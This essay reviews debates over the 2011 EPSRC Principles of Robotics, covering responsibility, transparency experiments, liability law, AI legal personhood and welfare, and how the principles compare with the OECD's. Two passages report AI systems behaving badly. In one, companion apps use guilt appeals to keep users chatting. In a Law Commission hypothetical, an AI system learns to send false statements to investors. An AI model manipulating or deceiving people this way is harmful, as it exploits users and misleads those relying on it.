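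Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, argues that the Principles failed to last because the people at the retreat lacked an adequate understanding of what it means to be human. He says they relied on an outdated humanism and imagined human beings in a simple form that either never existed or will soon disappear as technology changes people and their relations with one another. He wants robot ethics to start by recognizing that human beings are "plural and contingent", meaning that they differ from one another and have no fixed essence.

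The objection is strongest when the machine is part of the person. A woman with a powered artificial arm that learns from her movements may not experience it as a tool. The arm is still a product, and under rule 3 it should be safe and secure. But if it knocks over a child, the rule that humans, not robots, are responsible does not determine whether she did it or the arm malfunctioned.

Bryson does not address this in any of her replies. She regards the blurring as a danger, because companies and governments can more easily manipulate people who identify with machines, whereas Szollosy wants ethics to adapt to it. Still, rule 2 can be defended without much humanism. A court can decide who should pay for the child's injuries without a theory of human nature, and courts have always dealt with people who differ. Szollosy gives good reason to distrust a sharp line between the person who chooses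 and the thing that serves, but he would need a further argument to show that people should answer for less than they do now.

### Who answers for what

The philosopher Paula Boddington accepts that people are responsible and robots are not, and asks what follows when a robot takes over a person's job. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that this replaces a responsible agent with something that cannot be responsible. Somebody else in the organisation must take on the duties that went with the job, or people will overlook them.

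Her main example is a robot that helps hospital patients drink. Dehydration is common among elderly patients and can leave them confused, so the robot meets a real need. Suppose it works perfectly and never spills a drink or scalds anyone. Patients who drink more may wet the bed more often. Busy staff may respond by fitting catheters, and some patients then develop an incontinence from which they rarely recover. These patients need specialist accommodation when they leave, and they stay in hospital until someone finds it. Other patients may fall on the way to the toilet.

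This case is harder than that of a care robot that knocks a man over in his hallway, because the machine has not malfunctioned. The manufacturer supplied a safe product and the hospital used it as intended. A nursing assistant who brought the drinks might have noticed that a patient would soon need the toilet, but nobody had written this down as part of the job. Boddington observes that low-paid staff do much of the care that matters, and that managers may not know everything those staff do. Once a robot takes over, what was once seen as an assistant's careless failure may be seen as difficulty in operating a machine.

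She wants the Principles to call for testing robots where people will use them, and for designers and users to work out together who is responsible for such side effects. She also doubts that it is realistic in a hospital to name one responsible person, as rule 5 seems to require.

The group's commentary on rule 5 allowed for shared liability, but its example was a robot that malfunctions because of bad design and a user's alterations. Bryson maintains that responsibility for robots is no different from responsibility for other manufactured goods, so existing law should be adequate. That covers a robot that scalds a patient, but it does little for the patients in Boddington's example. Of all the objections in the issue, the defenders address hers the least. It is also the hardest for them to dismiss, because it does not depend on any claim about robot minds and follows from the rule they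 cared about most.

In *Legal vs. ethical obligations* (2017), the philosopher Vincent Müller finds a different problem in the same rule. He agrees with the general direction of the Principles but complains that the drafters mixed up what the law already requires with what they thought ethics demands. An act can be legal but unethical, or the reverse. A designer who reads that robots "should" comply with the law might take this as a recommendation, when ignoring it could lead to punishment. Restating the law also takes up so much of the text that it leaves little room to ask for anything more.

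The phrase "as far as is practicable" in rule 2 is his clearest example. Nobody can normally tell a judge that they obeyed the law as far as was practicable. He finds similar trouble elsewhere:

- Rule 1 more or less repeats the position in European countries, where only states may have weapons of war. If the authors also wanted to keep armed robots from the police, they were going beyond the law and should have argued for it.
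- A robot that nobody sells, such as one in a research laboratory, is not a "product" in the legal sense of rule 3.
- The responsible "person" in rule 5 may be a company, and user, seller and manufacturer may all be responsible at the same time.

Bryson's account of the Principles' purpose answers part of this. If the aim was to tell the public that ordinary law already applied to robots, restating the law was not a mistake. But that aim was also a reason to state the law accurately and to mark where the group was asking for more than the law required. The group could have marked these places throughout, as it did once in the commentary on rule 3, where it notes that its opposition to robots armed for self-defence goes further than existing law.

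Müller accepts the central claim of rule 2. He holds that even autonomous robots do not take ethical responsibility away from people, and that the law already deals with cases where a product goes wrong and it is hard to say which individual is liable. He would have put rule 2 first, as the most fundamental of the five. But he also wanted the authors to say openly what they had not settled, including Prescott's point at the workshop that nobody yet knows whether people will one day want to hold an artificial agent ethically responsible.

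## Where the two sides part and what later evidence shows

Deleting "just" from "just tools" would have settled part of the argument in the special issue. The rest depends on how people behave around machines, what the law can do after an accident, and whether a machine could ever have interests. Rewording the principles could not answer those questions, but some evidence on them has appeared since.

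### Attachment to a known machine

Rule 4 is based on the idea that people who can find out what a robot is will be harder to exploit. Prescott expected people to stay attached to a robot even after learning what it is. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, their 2017 paper for the special issue, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson considered the rule too weak. A manufacturer could satisfy it by putting technical documents online, which the user would then have to find, read and understand. They wanted a robot to be able to report at any time what it can do, how reliable it is, what it is trying to do and what its sensors detect. For this purpose, they were building a display that shows the robot's plan as a diagram and lights up each part as the robot acts on it.

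The same three researchers tested the display in two experiments, reported in *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017). They used a small tracked robot that roamed a pen looking for people and flashed coloured lights when it sensed a warm body. In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot online, and 23 of them also saw the display. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a Bristol science centre watched the robot in person, 27 of them with the display switched on. Everyone then described what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who did not know who had seen the display marked the answers out of six.

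| | Video, no display | Video with display | Live, no display | Live with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display nearly doubled the understanding scores, but they were still not far above half marks. One participant with a science or engineering degree wondered whether the robot was going to throw something into a bucket. Wortham and colleagues had expected people who saw the display to describe the robot in less human terms. In the video experiment, however, those people were more likely to say it was thinking, although this result was barely statistically significant and the live experiment did not replicate it. The researchers suggest that people had underestimated how much planning it takes to cross a room.

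They also asked people how the robot made them feel. At the science centre, 12 of the 27 people who saw the display ticked "happy", compared with 5 of the 28 who did not. The overall rise in reported emotion fell just short of statistical significance, but it does not support the idea that seeing a robot's inner workings weakens people's feelings.

These experiments support only the narrow claim that a good display helps strangers understand a simple robot. The robot was a tracked box that participants already knew was a machine, and they had too little time with it to grow fond of it. Theodorou and colleagues accept that transparency might make a companion robot for children less useful, since such a robot acts on the child's feelings. Wortham and Theodorou reviewed the literature in *Robot transparency, trust and utility* and found that the relationship between the three is complex, particularly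 outside industry.

Chatbots provide a better test, because millions of people confide in programs they know to be programs. That knowledge does make some difference. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) report nine experiments in which more than 6,000 people read supportive replies written by an AI. Those who believed a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive.

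People can become dependent on a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, all of whom knew they were talking to a chatbot. The heavier users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the types of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to spend on it. Heavier use may therefore have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used the chatbot more.

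The commercial abuse that the group feared in 2010 has also occurred. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. The apps answered more than a third of them with tactics such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the user was about to miss out. In the researchers' experiments, such replies kept people chatting well after they had said goodbye.

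The evidence so far favours Prescott on attachment and the Principles on the danger of exploitation. The Principles' remedy, letting users "lift the curtain", looks inadequate because users of a companion app have already done so. The two wordings of rule 4 also have different effects here. The semi-legal version rules out *deceptive* designs, so a company could reply that it had deceived nobody. The plain version rules out using "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users, which covers a pleading chatbot whether or not the user is fooled. A regulator would do better to start from the plain version.

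A decisive experiment would have to last months. Researchers could give regular users of a companion app either the ordinary version or one that repeatedly shows them how it works, and then show both groups requests for money. If the users who saw how the app works paid just as often as the others, transparency would not be protecting them.

Boden's two arguments about artificial companions have fared differently. She predicted on Robohub that an AI system would "never be able to match an appropriate human response" to someone's feelings. This has failed as a claim about the words a machine can produce. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) asked 556 people to judge written replies to personal troubles. Participants rated the AI's replies above those of trained crisis responders, and in one experiment they preferred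 the AI's replies to human replies even when they knew which were which.

Boden's argument about dignity did not depend on the prediction. In March 2010, six months before the Robotics Retreat, she published a three-page paper, *Conversationalists and confidants*, whose entire abstract is "Conversationalists, maybe – but confidants?" She was already willing to suppose that machines might talk well, but doubted that anyone should confide in them.

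Rubin's experiments support the factual part of that doubt. People want comfort from someone who cares, and they value the same words less when they come from a machine. But this also suggests that most people can tell the difference and discount the words. That makes it harder to say that the words degrade them, except perhaps when dementia prevents them from doing so.

### Finding the person responsible

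Transparency also affects whom people blame. Wortham and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave a robot less of the blame or credit for shared work, and the humans more, when the robot was more transparent. Boden and her co-authors would have welcomed this, since rule 2 of the Principles makes humans the responsible agents and they promise in their commentary that responsibility will always fall on at least one human. The doubters predict that machines that learn will eventually cause harm for which no one is at fault.

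Winfield explained the technical side of the problem to a parliamentary committee in 2016. Engineers test a safety-critical system on the assumption that its behaviour will not change. A system that learns does change its behaviour, so the test results soon no longer apply to it. Winfield added in *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance* that nobody can inspect a trained neural network and find out why it made a particular decision.

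In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a household robot that passes every test and meets every standard, then injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can find out why. The robot may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or calculated that stopping the child from making a mess would keep the house cleaner.

If the parents sue for negligence, they have to show that the harm was foreseeable and that someone failed to take reasonable care. Foreseeability is easier to show than it sounds, because even a small risk counts and nobody need have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, the claim fails and the family gets nothing, even though everyone involved is known and traceable.

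Criminal law can leave a similar gap. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors without anyone checking the messages. The system learns that false statements bring in more money. The relevant offence requires someone to have known a statement was false or been reckless about it. The staff never saw the messages, and they may not have had good reason to expect lies. The system cannot be prosecuted because it is not a legal person.

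Even where someone was careless, a claimant may struggle to work out who. One company may develop a general model, another may prepare medical data, a third may adapt the model to diagnose illness, and a hospital may use the result. The hospital can switch the system off but had little say in its design. The data company shaped the system without dealing with patients. The Law Commission thinks existing law may be able to resolve this, but says it is unclear what each organisation owes the patient. It also points out that the law has never required compensation for every harm, so a gap is a problem only if it defeats the purpose of liability.

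Legislators have responded mainly by assigning responsibilities in advance. The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must manage the risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The "deployer", an organisation that uses the system in its work, must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. A family using a robot at home is not a deployer. The Act sets separate obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models.

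Compensation falls under liability law, not the AI Act. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, partly closes the gap. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defects, whether or not they were careless. In judging whether a product was defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, and they can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive does not bind the UK, where the Law Commission published its *Product liability* consultation paper in October 2026, with responses due by 14 January 2027.

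Britain has gone furthest with self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed a Law Commission project, requires every self-driving vehicle to have an authorised company that is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat is immune from most driving offences while the car is driving itself. This is close to what the group wanted from rule 5.

The group was right that the law can always make a human or a company pay, provided that legislators choose which one beforehand. Rule 2 is therefore a policy that needs statutes and insurance to work, rather than a fact about robots, and Bryson's claim that existing law should be adequate was too optimistic. The doubters were right about fault, since a manufacturer can pay for the infant's injuries without having done anything wrong.

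Compensation also leaves the parents without an explanation. Winfield has long wanted robot accidents to be investigated the way air accidents are. *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) argues that such investigations help the public to trust a technology after something has gone wrong. Court cases will show whether the new rules work. If injured people keep losing because they cannot show a defect or find the right defendant, the promise in the commentary to rule 2 will have failed in practice.

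### Standing for the machine itself

Letting the machine be sued is one way to fill a liability gap. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. A group of experts replied in an open letter that legal personhood for robots would be ethically and legally inappropriate. According to the Law Commission, no further steps followed. In a 2020 resolution on liability for AI, the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

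The Law Commission raised legal personality for AI systems again in 2025 as a "perhaps radical" option, noting that the law can grant it to almost anything. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand already have some form of it. Personality could fill the gaps in liability, and it might encourage innovation by separating developers from liability for the harm their systems do. The main objection is that developers could use AI systems as "liability shields". The benefit to innovation and the objection have the same source, because the victim would have to recover whatever the developer no longer owes from a machine that may own nothing.

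Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has described how owners might exploit this. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. A company required to set aside money for each one could divide its business among many entities, each with very few assets. Many of them would also run on the same underlying model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once, and nobody would have the funds to pay for it.

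Boden's claim that computers cannot care does not rule out legal personhood for AI, because companies have it and have no feelings either. Fining a company works because its directors and shareholders mind losing money. Fining an AI entity with no people to bear the loss would work only if the system had learned to avoid fines. The Law Commission lists this kind of incentive among the arguments for AI legal personhood. A machine could respond to fines without minding them, much as a route planner avoids toll roads, but how well the law worked would then depend on how people had trained the machine.

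The Commission concluded that no present system clearly warranted personhood. It thought the option was "likely increasingly to be considered" if the technology advanced fast enough, as Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reported. Personhood looks like a worse way to compensate victims than compulsory insurance and strict liability for manufacturers, which also compensate them but don't shield anyone from liability.

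Prescott took machines seriously for a different reason, which was that he worried about robots that might suffer. A being, such as an animal, can deserve protection without being able to own property or appear in court. Few people in the industry discussed this in 2017. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argued that some AI systems could realistically be conscious or otherwise matter morally in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for signs of this. In 2025 Anthropic gave some of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters.

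Bryson's side has gained an ally in the industry too. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in a 2025 essay that companies should build AI "for people; not to be a person". He was mainly concerned about machines that merely *seem* conscious, because people would campaign for their rights, whereas Bryson's argument from ownership concerned machines that really were persons. Both conclude that developers should leave certain features out. A company can follow Suleyman's advice by changing how a chatbot talks, but to follow Bryson's it would need to know which features make something a person.

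Nobody yet knows whether any computer has feelings. A chatbot's own reports of its feelings are poor evidence, since it learned to talk from people who have feelings. Settling the question would require a theory of consciousness that had been validated on humans and animals and could also clearly determine which machines are conscious. Until then, Prescott is right that there is no reason in principle to reserve emotion for humans, as was Boden that nobody had shown a computer to have it.

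### Influence and resemblance

The best-documented effect of the Principles is on British Standard BS 8611. Winfield and Jirotka state that it "incorporates" the Principles, which supports what Bryson wrote when the standard came out. Winfield belonged to the standard's working group and Bryson attended two or three of its meetings as an observer, so both were in a position to know, though they also had an interest in saying so. According to Winfield, the standard also covers addiction and loss of employment, hazards that do not appear in the five rules. Like most standards, it is voluntary, and it offers guidance rather than a code of practice.

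In her 2023 note, Bryson makes the much bigger claim that the five AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and then the G20 adopted in 2019 are the "same five principles" that the UK group produced in 2011, in a slightly different order. The main difference she acknowledges is that the OECD replaced the rule on weapons with a principle on human well-being, but the two texts also differ in other ways.

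| UK rule (2011) | Nearest OECD principle (2019) | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No robots designed to kill, except for national security | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No match |
| 2. Humans are the responsible agents; robots should comply with law and rights | Human-centred values and fairness | Close on law, rights and privacy; the OECD adds fairness and does not deny that machines can be responsible |
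| 3. Robots are products and should be safe and secure | Robustness, security and safety | Close, though the OECD does not call AI a product |
| 4. No deceptive exploitation; machine nature transparent | Transparency and explainability | Both want people to know when they are dealing with a machine; the OECD adds explanations that let people challenge a result, and leaves out exploitation through false emotion |
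| 5. Name the person legally responsible | Accountability | Both hold people to account; the OECD spreads accountability according to role and does not ask for a named person |

The OECD text has good counterparts to rules 2 and 3 and partial ones to rules 4 and 5. It leaves out the two ideas that made the UK rules distinctive, that a robot is a tool and that its maker must not exploit the illusion that it has feelings.

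Even a closer match would not show that the OECD had borrowed from the UK. Winfield and Jirotka counted ten sets of principles for robots or AI by December 2017, seven of them published that year. They found much common ground, including avoiding harm, respecting rights, being transparent and keeping responsibility with humans. Anyone drafting principles in 2019 could have found these ideas in half a dozen places. Bryson can fairly say that the UK group was early, but her note cites no record that the OECD's drafters used the group's text.
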